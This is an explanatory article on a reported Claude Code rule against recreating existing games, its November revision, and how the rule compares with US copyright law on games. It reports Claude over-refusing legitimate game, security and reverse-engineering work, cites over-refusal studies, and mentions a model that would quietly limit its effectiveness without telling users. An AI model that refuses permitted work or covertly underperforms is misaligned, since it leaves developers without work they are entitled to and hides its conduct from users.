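Nearly all the evidence consists of individual reports. Nobody appears to have published a rate, such as the share of legitimate game requests that Claude Code refused. A count of GitHub issues can't provide one, because developers whose games Claude kept building had no reason to file an issue, and some whose requests were refused probably reworded them and moved on. An outsider could estimate the rate by sending Opus 5.5 the same few hundred game requests with and without the two sentences and comparing the answers.

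Anthropic has confirmed that some of the refusals were mistakes. In early November, Osmani wrote that Claude Code had pushed back on game projects "it should have just built", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*.

### Named games, own games and commissions

Developers often describe a new game by naming an old one, because "*Tetris*, but the pieces melt" is shorter than a full explanation. The first rule gave Claude no guidance on such requests, so Claude could take the name as a sign that the user wanted a copy. The evidence that it did is mostly indirect. Anthropic's revised rule expressly lets users name an existing game, probably because some users had run into the problem.

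A request is no clearer when it leaves out the game's name. Blake (2026), in *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games*, imagines a user who describes the core of a famous game without naming it, asking for a top-down fantasy adventure with puzzles, a silent hero and a sword that gathers elemental powers. A model that blocked any request that named a game would allow this one and stop the one about melting *Tetris* pieces.

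One complaint about a famous name came after the revision, but it is a doubtful example of a false refusal. In GamesRadar+'s *Claude models are starting to refuse work on Pokemon fan projects*, published on 11 November, the developer Big Kid Nation blamed an Anthropic crackdown for Claude's refusals to work on such projects. The developer was making *Pokemon Arena 2D*, in which players choose their creatures' moves in real time. Big Kid Nation had reported spending up to $2,000 a month on the game and working 10 to 14 hours a day for most of the year, and said the project had never taken any money.

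GamesRadar+ points out that *Pokemon Arena 2D* doesn't recreate any specific Pokémon game. Claude should therefore have helped under the wording of the first rule. But the game uses Pokémon's creatures and move names, so it comes close to the infringement that Osmani gave as the reason for the rule. The developer also referred to "Claude models", not Claude Code, so the refusals may have had another cause.

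Refusals to work on a developer's own game would be the clearest mistakes, since Osmani had said that such games should keep working, but there is little documentation of them. Tom's Hardware reported them in general terms. Constantin's report has two cases involving a developer's own game, but both concern security code, which a different safeguard probably blocked. The most detailed complaint about the game rule itself came from someone doing commissioned work.

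### The Conflict Simulations case

The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC makes personalized digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. A board wargame simulates a battle or campaign with a printed map, cardboard counters for military units and a rulebook that can run to dozens of pages. A faithful digital version has to reproduce much of the original design.

On 30 October the owner opened issue 106167 on Claude Code's tracker. According to Constantin, the owner wrote that Claude Code now refused the work and cited an instruction against reproducing games. The owner argued that such a rule "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work".

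The owner later revised this account, writing that Claude had worked normally until asked to check whether the rule affected the projects, and had then kept refusing, even in new sessions.

After the support bot replied that the policy covered all customers, both of the owner's support tickets went to human staff, and the owner filed an appeal. The owner also asked Anthropic to aim the rule at real copyright infringement and to give professionals a way to verify themselves.

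One commenter on the thread did not sympathize and argued that the projects were no different from any other reverse-engineered port unless the owner was working for the rights holders.

The strength of this objection depends on what it means for the clients to "own the games". Making a digital edition is ordinary work if the client is a publisher that owns the rights to the wargame, but a hobbyist who bought a boxed copy doesn't own the design or the artwork. The word "personalized" suggests that the clients are hobbyists, but that is a guess.

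The best-known complaint about the rule may therefore not describe a false refusal. The rule barred recreations of "a specific existing game" without limiting this to video games, and a digital version of a particular board wargame fits those words well. Claude refused work that Anthropic had no reason to stop if the clients hold the rights, but did roughly what Anthropic wanted if they only own copies.

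The same uncertainty about who holds the rights to each game weakens both remedies. Checking that the owner is a real professional would not answer the commenter's question about those rights. Anthropic would have to look at each game's contracts to answer it. A rule aimed only at infringement would also require Claude to know who holds the rights.

### Why Claude may have refused only when asked

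We can only infer why Claude changed course, but the sequence fits how a model handles a short instruction. Developers usually ask for small things, such as a fix to how the program measures the distance between two units. Such a request doesn't raise the question of whether the whole project recreates an existing game, and the two-sentence instruction is a tiny part of a long prompt.

The owner's question made Claude classify the project under the rule. The rule had only two categories, games to build and recreations not to build, and didn't mention commissions or licenses. On this explanation, Claude had been overlooking the rule until the owner asked about it, and the question didn't cause Claude to misread it.

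Alternatively, the rule may have reached the owner's copy of Claude Code later than 27 October. VPNLab had found no sign of it on one installation on 30 October, the day the owner filed the issue. The owner may have seen chasm's post and asked Claude about the rule just after it reached their copy. That would be something of a coincidence, but it would explain the days of undisturbed work.

The two sentences also forbade Claude a category of work without giving a reason. A programmer given the same two sentences by an employer could at least ask what the concern was before turning down a client.

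An earlier instruction caused refusals that were plainly mistakes. *Regression*, a user's complaint discussed on Hacker News, describes a reminder to look for malware that came with every file an agent read in Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service from Anthropic. The reminder was presumably there to stop work on malicious code, but the agent would conclude that a file was harmless, take the reminder to mean that it must not write any code at all, and quit. The user's company paid for each failed session.

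Another user in that discussion told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped scanning the files. The same approach was less likely to work for game developers, because under the first rule Claude was not supposed to rely on a user's claim that a game was original.

Even an instruction about style can reduce Claude Code's performance. *Anthropic publishes Claude Code post‑mortem and issues fixes* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of a line it had added to the system prompt, which limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer. The line was not about code quality, but Claude Code's score on Anthropic's internal evaluations fell by 3 percent. Anthropic could detect that drop by comparing scores, but it could detect a drop in Claude's willingness to build legitimate games only with a test that included such games.

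### How a refusal can carry over

A commenter on the Conflict Simulations thread suggested that the project's memory or Git history now contained a record of the refusal, and the owner planned to try clearing it. Whether the project counts as a recreation is a close call, and Claude might have decided it either way in a fresh session. But if Claude had written its earlier verdict into its notes, it would have that verdict to read before deciding again. Deleting the conversation would not help, because the notes are in a separate file.

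A little evidence suggests that commit messages can affect what Claude Code does. *Claude Code Reportedly Refuses Requests or Charges Extra When Commits Mention "OpenClaw"* describes developers' reports of refusals or extra charges when a project's history contained the name of another AI tool. The report doesn't establish the cause, which could be an ordinary software check for the name rather than the model's reading of the history.

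Refusing one request doesn't always make a model more likely to refuse the next. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine production models and found that after refusing a large request, some were more willing to grant a smaller one and others were less willing.

The owner could test the commenter's theory by copying only the source files into a new folder, without Claude's notes or the Git history, and asking for the same small fix in a new session. If Claude made the fix there but still refused in the old folder, the notes or Git history would be the likely cause. If it refused in both, the rule and the code would be enough to explain the refusals.

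### Over-refusal in a security competition

Researchers use the term over-refusal for the wider problem of models turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied it in 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Any refusal was a mistake because all the requests were legitimate.

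The conversations involved three models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals. They counted flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too vague to act on. By this broad measure, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, against 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama.

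The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a term such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused most often when asked to do the tasks that defenders most needed. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack, but none of the requests to analyze logs.

Models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% for the rest. Students could have explained themselves mainly when a task looked suspicious, which would produce the same gap, so Campbell and colleagues retried the same tasks without the statements of permission. The rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often invent them.

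*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found something similar in small models, which refused more when a request invoked legal authority.

A game developer who tells Claude that a client commissioned the work is in much the same position as the students. The statement may be true, but Claude can't check it, and anyone copying a game could say the same thing. Nobody has tested whether explanations made Claude more likely to refuse game requests, so that is still a guess.

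The study's percentages don't apply to games, because its models date from 2024 and their refusals came from training, whereas the game rule was text in a prompt. *AOR-Bench* (2026) did test system prompts, although on models that take spoken input. It found that the same model's over-refusal rate could change noticeably with the system prompt. A prompt that called for closer scrutiny raised refusals in some models, but in others it had little effect or even lowered them. So Anthropic could not have reliably predicted the effect of its two sentences just by reading them.

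### Notice, exemptions and appeals

Some of the anger was about how Anthropic introduced the rule. The changelog didn't mention it, and developers learned of it from a refusal or a stranger's post on X. Developers in the middle of paid jobs had no chance to finish under the old instructions or warn their clients.

Anthropic had a similar dispute in June. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company had disclosed in a technical document that Claude Fable would limit its effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models and would not tell users when it did so. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made those safeguards visible. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

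The game rule was less hidden than the June safeguard in one respect, since Claude told the owner of Conflict Simulations that it had refused because of an instruction against reproducing games. A user who knows that can reword the request or find another tool. The June safeguard could have left a researcher with poor work and no idea why. But Anthropic had described the June safeguard in a public document before the outcry, while it published nothing about the game rule until chasm had posted the text.

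The owner of Conflict Simulations also ran into the lack of exemptions. The support bot's answer allowed no exception for a license or a contract, but Osmani invited developers to send in refusals of "something that's yours". Anthropic was in effect giving two different answers. A developer who wrote to support but didn't follow Osmani on X could reasonably have concluded that the rule had no exceptions.

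Osmani's offer was also awkward for contractors, because a stranger may not be able to verify from a post that a game built for a client is "yours" in any sense. Messaging one employee is also a slow remedy for someone whose session has just stopped, even if that employee answers quickly. Blake expected some developers to switch to open-source models or models running on their own machines, where Anthropic's instructions don't apply.

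### Blocks on security work and reverse engineering

Other complaints from the same weeks had no obvious connection to copying games. Constantin reports that Claude Code's cybersecurity safeguards flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review, each for the developer's own game. Anti-cheat software looks for programs that secretly read or change a running game's memory, so its code describes the tricks that cheats and some malware use. A security review likewise searches for ways to break in. The models in the competition study often refused legitimate requests of these kinds.

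Users of a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything also complained. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code, and people do it to repair software as well as to copy it. According to Blake, Claude refused to help some of these users analyze Windows crash dumps, the records Windows saves when it crashes, or remove unwanted software from smart TVs.

Tom's Hardware at first suggested that the game rule might be causing the reverse-engineering blocks. On 2 November it said it now had direct reports of the blocks, but it still wrote only that Anthropic was "possibly" denying reverse engineering. Blake lists among the article's main points that Osmani had confirmed the rule was blocking security research, but Osmani's post of 30 October mentions only games.

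The game rule probably did not cause the blocks Blake describes involving a crash dump and a television, since neither is a game. A separate cybersecurity safeguard is a more likely cause, though Anthropic had not confirmed one when Blake's article appeared. The cause is harder to identify for a project to port an old game. The game rule could block it because the result looks like a recreation, and a cybersecurity safeguard could block it because the work involves taking a program apart.

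The reason shown to the user is the best clue to which safeguard blocked a request, although a model's account of its own refusal can be wrong. The reason shown to the owner of Conflict Simulations mentioned reproducing games. Another developer reported a reason that mentioned cybersecurity policies, in *Someone using Claude Code with Zig getting blocked?*, a thread on a forum for the programming language Zig. Claude Code had written the developer's simple program in February and later refused to modify it. The developer wrote that the program used certificates to confirm identity but otherwise had nothing to do with security, and that Claude worked without trouble on a different codebase with similar authentication.

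## The revision of early November 2026

Osmani announced the revised rule on X within a week of confirming the first one. The date of the post depends on the time zone. *Claude Code修改游戏开发限制* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives it as 4 November, Beijing time. The article went online just after two that afternoon, when it was still the evening of 3 November in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

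The post opened by mentioning developers who "ran into Claude Code pushing back on game projects", according to Tom's Hardware. Ifeng reports that Osmani admitted the first rule had been too broad and said Anthropic had changed it in Claude Code version 2.1.317, again for Claude Opus 5.5. Users could now refer to an existing game to describe how they wanted their own to play. Claude would still refuse explicit requests for copies, but would suggest an original game instead. Osmani asked developers to report cases where Claude wrongly refused to work on their own games, and said Anthropic would keep refining the rule.

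In the first post, Osmani justified the rule by citing Anthropic's usage policy. According to ifeng's summary of the second post, the aim is to help developers make original games as far as possible while protecting the makers of existing games from people who use AI to copy those games.

ifeng describes the new instruction without quoting it, so the evidence for what Claude now receives is Osmani's description. Anthropic may have edited the original two sentences, added a third or started again. Anyone running version 2.1.317 with Opus 5.5 should be able to find the wording in Claude Code's conversation logs.

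"Too broad" could mean that the first rule's text forbade too much, or that Claude applied it to projects the text didn't forbid. A version of *Tetris* with melting pieces is not a recreation of *Tetris*, and the first rule didn't bar Claude from building it. For a project like that, the revision corrects a misreading. The announcement didn't permit any kind of game that the first rule had forbidden, and copies remained off limits. Tom's Hardware described the change in its headline as a loosening of the ban, which is fair as a description of what users should notice.

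### Why the version number matters

Osmani linked the change to a version of Claude Code, although the first rule had reportedly come from Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic could have replaced it without releasing a new version. Anthropic may have moved the text into the program itself, so that users receive it when they update. Alternatively, the servers may send the new text only to recent versions, or Osmani may just have named the version that was current that day.

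The installation that VPNLab checked on 30 October was version 2.1.310. If the revised rule came with the program, a developer who stayed on that version could have kept receiving the first rule for weeks and concluded that the revision didn't work. This could easily happen at a company that tests each update before letting its staff install it. The command "claude --version" shows which version a user has.

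On 6 November Anthropic added a setting, CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS, that may affect the game rule. It stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, so each flag takes the default value built into the program. Users can now do this without also turning off telemetry, the usage data sent to Anthropic. The first rule reportedly arrived under a feature flag, so the setting would probably have blocked it. It would block the revised rule only if that rule still arrives the same way. The changelog doesn't connect the setting with games. A user could check by running one session with the setting on and one with it off, then comparing the logged system prompts.

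### Naming a game to describe another

ifeng reports that developers were angry because Claude Code could refuse a project when the user had only mentioned an existing game as a reference. Under the revised rule, the name alone should no longer cause a refusal.

Suppose a user asks for a farming game with a shop like the one in *Stardew Valley*. That shop sells different seeds each season and closes one day a week, so the player has to plan ahead. The user can convey all of this by naming the game. Claude then has to work out which features the user means, build something that works similarly, and leave out the original shopkeeper, dialogue and artwork. According to ifeng's account, the result should be an original game of the same type, so Claude may not reuse a game's characters just because the user is allowed to name it.

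The rule is harder to apply when the user wants more than the shop from *Stardew Valley*. A request for the shop, fishing, mine, festivals and marriages includes only mechanics, and Claude could reasonably build any one of them, but together they make up much of the game. Nothing in the reports of Osmani's post suggests a limit on how many mechanics a new game may borrow.

A user could also copy a game gradually, asking for the shop on Monday and the fishing on Tuesday. As Osmani described it, the revised rule depends largely on what the user asks for, and Claude might never receive a request that sounds like copying. Claude had reportedly worked on Conflict Simulations' board wargames for days before the owner raised the question. The revision therefore probably helps people who copy games gradually as well as honest developers.

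### Asking for a copy

If a user asks outright for a copy, Claude should decline and propose an original game instead. Tom's Hardware describes this as a game in the same genre, while ifeng describes it as one that offers a similar experience. A realistic tractor-driving simulation could be in the same genre as *Stardew Valley*, but a game that offered a similar experience would presumably have a small farm, a village and changing seasons. Both reports paraphrase Osmani, so it is unclear how closely Claude's proposal should resemble the game the user asked to copy.

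The first rule told Claude to build genre games, so Claude could have proposed one, but neither of the rule's two sentences told it to do so. A user who got a bare refusal had to guess whether different wording would help. Now the user can accept the offer and Claude can start work. That will satisfy someone who wanted a cosy farming game and mentioned *Stardew Valley* as the obvious example, but not someone who wanted *Stardew Valley* itself in a browser.

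The offer should also make Claude's mistakes easier to fix. If Claude mistakes an honest project for a copy and proposes a different game, the user can see the misunderstanding and reply that only the shop should be similar. Claude may give that reply less weight if the new wording keeps a clause from the first rule, which told Claude not to build a recreation even if the user called it original.

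An offer needs someone there to accept it, however. Developers can run Claude Code from a script with nobody at the keyboard, and in such a session an offer would stop the job just as a refusal would. Claude might instead build the game it would have suggested, and the user would return to several hours of work on a game they hadn't requested. Both reports describe an offer or suggestion, so stopping seems more likely.

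### One farming game under both rules

The table shows how the first rule and the revised one apply to four requests for a farming game. The last column separates what Osmani announced from what is inferred from the first rule's text and reports of the revision.

| Request | First rule | Revised rule | Basis for the revised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farming game with a shop like *Stardew Valley*'s | Allowed as a genre game, but Claude might refuse because of the name | Claude should build it | Announced |
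| *Stardew Valley* with a new title and new names for the villagers | Forbidden, since a new name made no difference | Claude should decline and offer an original farming game | Refusal and offer announced for copies; treatment of renamed copies inferred |
| A digital version of a client's board game about farming, made under license | Unclear, but the wording pointed towards refusal | Still unclear; Claude might offer a different farming game | Inferred |
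| The user's own unfinished farming game | Allowed, unless Claude mistook it for a recreation | Claude should continue the work | Osmani asked for reports of refusals; the rest inferred |

The treatment of renamed copies had been one of the most noticed parts of the first rule. The day before the announcement, Morri (2026) put it in the headline of *Claude Code ya no te va a recrear un juego que existe*, telling readers of a Mexican gaming site that changing the name wouldn't help. Anthropic has a good reason to keep that part, because without it the rule would stop only people who admit they want a copy. But if a user hands over a design document closely based on *Stardew Valley*, with every name changed and no mention of the source, Claude would have to recognize the game from its design.

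The new offer doesn't help with the licensed board game. The publisher owns a board game about farming and wants a digital edition of it, so a contractor can't deliver a different game. The contractor may do best by explaining little, because truthfully mentioning that the game is already on sale could prompt Claude to check the project against the rule.

Claude Code should never have refused to work on a user's own game, because the first rule expressly allowed games made from the user's designs and assets. Osmani again asked for reports of such refusals, which implied that Anthropic expected some to continue. These refusals are most likely to affect games that resemble a famous title, by design or by chance.

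### Which complaints the revision answered

The revision directly addresses the complaint about named games, but only partly addresses the complaint from developers whose own games Claude had refused to help with. Osmani acknowledged that Claude had refused legitimate projects and asked to hear about other cases, but ifeng's account of the announcement mentions no new way for Claude to confirm that a user owns a game.

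The announcement, as reported, gave no exemption to rights holders or their contractors. Before the revision, Constantin reported that the owner of Conflict Simulations had asked for a rule aimed at actual infringement and a way to verify professionals. Anthropic already offers security researchers something similar. When one of its cybersecurity safeguards blocks a request, Claude Code shows a sentence about the Cyber Verification Program. On 9 November, Anthropic made that sentence consistent with the one on its claude.ai site. A contractor with a signed license to copy a game may get only an offer to build a different one.

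Anthropic gave somewhat better notice of the revised rule than of the first. Users had discovered the first rule themselves, but an employee announced the revised one and gave a version number. The announcement was again a post on X. The main lists in the changelog for 3 and 4 November contain about 40 additions and changes, none of which mentions games. The changelog collapses long lists of bug fixes and improvements, so a line about the rule could be in one of those.

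Anthropic does list changes to Claude's instructions in the changelog, so if the rule is missing, it isn't because Anthropic considers such instructions too minor to include. On 6 November the changelog recorded a change to what Claude is told after a safeguard stops one of its sub-agents. On 9 November it recorded that Claude's design guidance now treats the typefaces Inter and Space Grotesk as good defaults. A game developer whose project had stalled because of the rule would have found either of these changes more easily than the rule itself.

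ifeng's account does not cover refusals stored in a project's memory, which could prevent the revision from helping the people who had complained. A developer who installs version 2.1.317 still has any note Claude wrote in October saying that the project is a recreation. Claude would then read the revised rule alongside a decision made under the first one, and might either reconsider or offer to build something else.

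The developer can delete the line from the notes. A commit message is harder to remove, because that means rewriting the project's Git history, which can disrupt anyone else working on the same code. Adding a dated line to CLAUDE.md saying that the rule has changed and the project should be reassessed may be enough. None of this will help if the project still counts as a recreation under the revised rule, as the board wargames may well do.

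Anthropic also didn't answer the complaints about reverse engineering. Tom's Hardware had put them in the same headline as the game rule on 2 November, and three days later it wrote that Anthropic had completely blocked its AI tools from cloning and reverse-engineering games. That overstates the first rule, which didn't mention reverse engineering. ifeng's account of the revision covers only game development. A user whom Claude had refused to help with a Windows crash dump therefore had no reason to expect version 2.1.317 to change that.

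A separate change might have helped a few of those users. On 30 October, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles some requests that its safeguards flag. In certain configurations, it now retries them on another model instead of refusing. It is unclear from the changelog whether this affects reverse engineering.

### Use of the revised rule up to December

There is little published evidence of how Claude Code behaves under the revised rule. The most encouraging account is *Seven Tricks for Making Better Action Games with Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide by abagames published on 21 November. The developer writes that a person can make a game with the model just by saying "make a game like this" and then complaining about the parts that need fixing.

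This fits the revised rule but hardly tests it. The word "this" could refer to any idea, and the guide is about making action games feel better to play. In the collection of browser games that abagames links to, the AI agent's instructions are to follow the user's brief or, if the idea is still open, to draw two constraints at random. A game that starts from two random constraints is unlikely to be a copy of a famous one. A better test would be to name an existing game, then request one of its mechanics several times and the whole game several times.

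The complaint about *Pokemon Arena 2D* came a week after the revision. It is weak evidence that Claude was still refusing too much, because permission to refer to another game's mechanics wouldn't cover Pokémon's creatures.

Whether the rule applies may also depend on the model. Osmani described both versions of the rule as applying to Opus 5.5. On 9 November Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Code without stating in the changelog entry whether the game rule applies to that model. If Anthropic never extended the rule to Fable 5.2, a user could avoid it by switching models in Claude Code. Fable 5.2 might still refuse to copy a game because of its training or another safeguard.

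No later change to the rule had come to light by early December. The changelog's main lists up to 10 November don't mention the rule. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.335 by 3 December, according to *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) from Releasebot, a site that collects software updates. Releasebot's summary of that release doesn't mention games either. Anthropic could again have changed the rule without announcing it, so neither source rules out a later change.

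## What is still refused, compared with copyright law

After the revision, Claude Code should still decline to copy a specific existing game, probably even under a new name. Anthropic justified the original rule by citing its ban on infringing other people's intellectual property, so US copyright law is the natural comparison. Both the rule and the law forbid the most obvious copies, but the rule also forbids some projects that the law allows, and it allows others that a court might find infringing.

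### Ideas and expression

US copyright covers original works, but section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Lawyers call this the distinction between ideas and expression. In a game, the rules and systems of play are ideas, while the drawings, music, dialogue, code and sequence of images and sounds on screen are expression.

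In *Tetris Holding, LLC v. Xio Interactive, Inc.* (2012), Judge Freda Wolfson traces the principle to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book that taught a new system of bookkeeping. A rival had produced similar ledger forms. The Court held that copyright in the book gave its author no exclusive right to the system, or to the forms people needed to use it. An inventor who wants to control a system has to get a patent. Game mechanics can qualify for one (Nintendo patented those of the puzzle game *Dr. Mario*), so a patent may still protect mechanics that copyright law leaves free to copy.

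Two further doctrines limit what a game's owner can claim. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect expression that is inseparable from the idea. Tic-tac-toe needs a three-by-three grid, so no one can own the grid. Under *scènes à faire*, copyright does not protect stock elements that a subject more or less requires. In a 2005 case about arcade golf games, a federal appeals court held that a realistic golf game needs clubs, sand traps and a wind meter, so a competitor could use them too.

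Courts often have to divide a single game this way. In a 1982 case about *Pac-Man*, an appeals court protected the maze, the dots and the scoring table only against virtually identical copying. It still found that a rival had infringed, because its characters were too much like Pac-Man and the ghosts. The same year, a New Jersey court compared *Galaxian* with the earlier *Space Invaders* and found nothing in common except the idea of defending a base or rocket ship against hordes of aliens. Borrowing only that idea is lawful, and Claude Code's permission for genre games covers it.

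### Tetris v. Xio

In *Tetris*, pieces made of four squares fall down a narrow board, and the player turns and shifts them to complete horizontal lines, which then disappear. Desiree Golden formed a company called Xio Interactive to make a multiplayer version for the iPhone. Tetris Holding, which owns the copyrights, refused Xio's request for a license. Xio downloaded the official iPhone game to use in development and took legal advice on what it could copy. It released its game, *Mino*, in May 2009. Tetris Holding complained to Apple, which removed *Mino* from its store, and sued Xio that December.

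*Mino* had the same seven pieces as *Tetris*, in nearly the same bright colors and with the same shading on each square. Its board was the same size, ten squares wide and twenty high. It also had the preview of the next piece, the "ghost" outline that shows where a falling piece will land, the "garbage" lines of random blocks that make the board harder to clear, and the screen that fills with squares when the player loses. But Xio did not copy the source code or the exact images.

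Xio admitted the copying but argued that it was lawful, because every element it had taken was either a rule of the game or served the game's function, and only a patent could protect those. For example, it said the ghost outline helped the player aim and the garbage lines made play harder.

Wolfson rejected this argument because almost everything on a game's screen is somehow connected to how the game works. If that connection were enough to remove protection, a game would have hardly any copyright left. She held that copyright protects a designer's way of presenting a rule unless there are very few or no other ways to present it.

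She then described the idea of *Tetris* in general terms: a player rotates falling pieces made of square blocks to fill horizontal lines, and loses if the pile reaches the top. Anyone may use that idea. Xio's own expert had conceded that a designer could draw the pieces in almost unlimited ways and the game would still work. Xio could also have chosen another board size, and Wolfson suggested 15 squares by 8. She put screenshots of the two games side by side in her opinion and wrote that an ordinary user could not tell which was which.

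Tetris Holding won without a trial. It also won on trade dress, the distinctive look by which customers recognize a product, and later obtained a permanent injunction, as IPWatchdog's *Tetris Gets Permanent Injunction Against Xio* (2013) reports.

The weakest part of the decision is probably its treatment of the seven shapes. They determine which gaps a player can fill, so they look at least partly like rules. Patent Arcade's *Tetris Holding, LLC v. Xio Interactive, Inc.* describes the protection as expansive and notes that some found it controversial. The ruling also came from a single district judge, so other courts need not follow it, and Xio had conceded nearly everything except the legal question. Wolfson wrote that some of the smaller elements might not have amounted to infringement on their own. She could not see one of them, a change of color when a piece locks into place, in the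 videos of either game, but Xio had not disputed that it was there.

*Mino* matters to Claude Code users mainly because Xio wrote its own program and still infringed. A game can infringe even if a model writes every line of it from scratch.

### Copies with new art

A copy that plays like the original but looks different is harder to judge. In *Triple Town*, a puzzle game by the studio Spry Fox, three pieces of grass combine into a bush, three bushes into a tree, and so on up to floating castles, while hostile bears get in the way. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Spry Fox's Triple Town triumph sees studio pick up Yeti Town IP*, Spry Fox had approached the publisher 6waves LolApps about publishing the game and given the company early access. 6waves then released *Yeti Town*.

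Spry Fox sued in January 2012. According to Rose (2012), it claimed that *Yeti Town* had copied the mechanics, the tutorial text, the interface and even the in-game store prices. 6waves replied that it had taken only elements that copyright does not protect. It also said that another company had developed *Yeti Town* independently and that it had merely bought that company, though Patent Arcade's *Bears Versus Yetis the Triple Town Copyright Infringement Case* found no apparent evidence for this.

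In September 2012 the judge refused to dismiss the case. GamesIndustry.biz's *Triple Town-Yeti Town lawsuit can proceed* quotes the judge's remark that the question was "not whether the games are similar (they certainly are)" but whether the similarity infringed Spry Fox's rights. According to Patent Arcade's *Case Closed*, the court noted that copyright in a game can cover its plot, theme, dialogue, mood, setting, pace and characters. 6waves might have taken those things even though it had drawn different characters. The two companies settled and Spry Fox got the rights to *Yeti Town*, so no court decided whether the game infringed.

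Copiers have won such cases too. In *Data East v. Epyx* (1988), two companies had made karate games with similar fighters, moves and scenery. An appeals court ruled for the alleged copier because these were the stock elements of a karate match. The court also considered that the Commodore home computer could show only a few colors and simple moving figures, which left designers fewer ways to make their games look different. Wolfson did not follow the case when she ruled on *Tetris*, partly because *Tetris* depicts nothing in the real world and so has no stock imagery.

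Copyright claims over games with fictional settings can fail as well. *DaVinci Editrice v. ZiKo Games* (2016) concerned *Bang!*, a card game in which a sheriff, deputies and outlaws have secret roles in the Wild West. ZiKo published a game with very similar rules, set in ancient China. A federal court in Texas ruled for ZiKo because the two games shared mostly rules, and ZiKo had its own art and characters.

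A developer who copies a game's mechanics but makes new art, text and characters therefore has a good chance of winning in court. The risk of losing grows as the new version keeps more of the original's specific choices, such as the sequence of objects or the wording of the tutorial.

### Projects the law allows and the rule may not

ZiKo would probably have had trouble getting Claude Code to make its game. A request for *Bang!* with Chinese generals instead of cowboys names a specific existing game and asks for all of it with a new setting. Claude could decide that the new setting makes the game original, or that it is little more than a new name.

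The rule also has no equivalent of fair use, the defense that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. In March, METR (2026), which tests AI models, had Claude Opus 4.6 build text-only versions of two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, to find out how hard a task an AI agent could manage. The results were mostly playable but somewhat broken. A broken text version made for research is unlikely to reduce sales of the original, and it contains none of the artwork. METR would therefore have a respectable fair use argument even if the model had repeated some of the wording on the cards. Under the revised rule, Claude Code should respond to the same request by offering to build a different card game.

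Permission is a simpler defense than fair use. A contractor with a license from the owner does not infringe copyright if the work stays within the license's terms. The Conflict Simulations board games would therefore be lawful if the clients held the rights, but Anthropic has announced no exception for such work.

Some owners have given permission to everyone. The published code of *Quake*, for example, has a license that lets anyone change and redistribute it on certain conditions. The license does not cover the game's levels, monsters and music, so a port that includes them still needs permission or players' own copies. A port of the code alone needs no further permission, even though *Quake* is a specific existing game, just like *Halo*.

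Taken literally, the first rule's ban on recreating "a specific existing game" covered chess, solitaire and tic-tac-toe, which no one owns. Claude would almost certainly have built any of them anyway, because a model can infer that the rule is about games that belong to someone. Claude could in principle make the same inference for a game with an open license, so mentioning the license might help.

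### Infringement that the rule may let through

Suppose a user asks Claude Code for a falling-block puzzle game without naming a title. Both versions of the rule allow this, because it is a genre request. The genre's conventions come mostly from *Tetris*, so Claude might well choose seven four-square pieces in bright colors, a board ten squares wide and twenty high, a ghost outline and a preview of the next piece. Wolfson held that all of these were protected expression. The user could end up with something close to *Mino* without asking for a copy of any game.

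The models' tendency to fall back on familiar material makes this more likely. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reported in August that AI models could only remake existing games, and that getting something that looked new took many rounds of prompting. Willison's raccoon burglars and matching trees suggest that this claim was too strong by October. But when a user gives only a short genre request, the model has to fill in the details, and the most familiar details are often someone else's.

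The revised rule's permission to name a game has a similar weakness. The user may want only the pace of *Triple Town*, but Claude also has to choose what the player will combine. If it picks plants that grow into buildings, with wild animals as obstacles, the game starts to resemble the one Spry Fox sued over.

Good faith would not necessarily protect the user. Xio researched the law before releasing *Mino*, but Wolfson wrote that believing one has applied the law correctly is no defense. An owner must still prove copying, usually by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. The law is unsettled on how this applies when the user has never seen the original but the model may have learned about it in training.

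The rule is about whole games, so it can also miss the use of a single character. Going by the *Pac-Man* ruling, a new platformer starring Nintendo's Mario would need a license even if it recreated no existing Mario game.

A developer who wants to stay safe can borrow Wolfson's method by writing down the idea of the game in a few general sentences, then checking everything on the screen that those sentences do not require. For a falling-block game, that means choosing new shapes, a different board and a different way to show that the game is over. Claude Code can help with all of that and, on request, list every feature that a player would associate with one particular title.

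### Decompilation and copy protection

Decompilation raises a separate question because a programmer usually has to copy a program to study it. The leading case is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted to sell its own games for Sega's Genesis console without a license, so it took apart the code of several Sega games to learn what a cartridge needed to run on the console, then wrote new games that met those requirements. A federal appeals court held that the copying was fair use because taking the code apart was the only way to reach the program's unprotected, functional parts, and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them.

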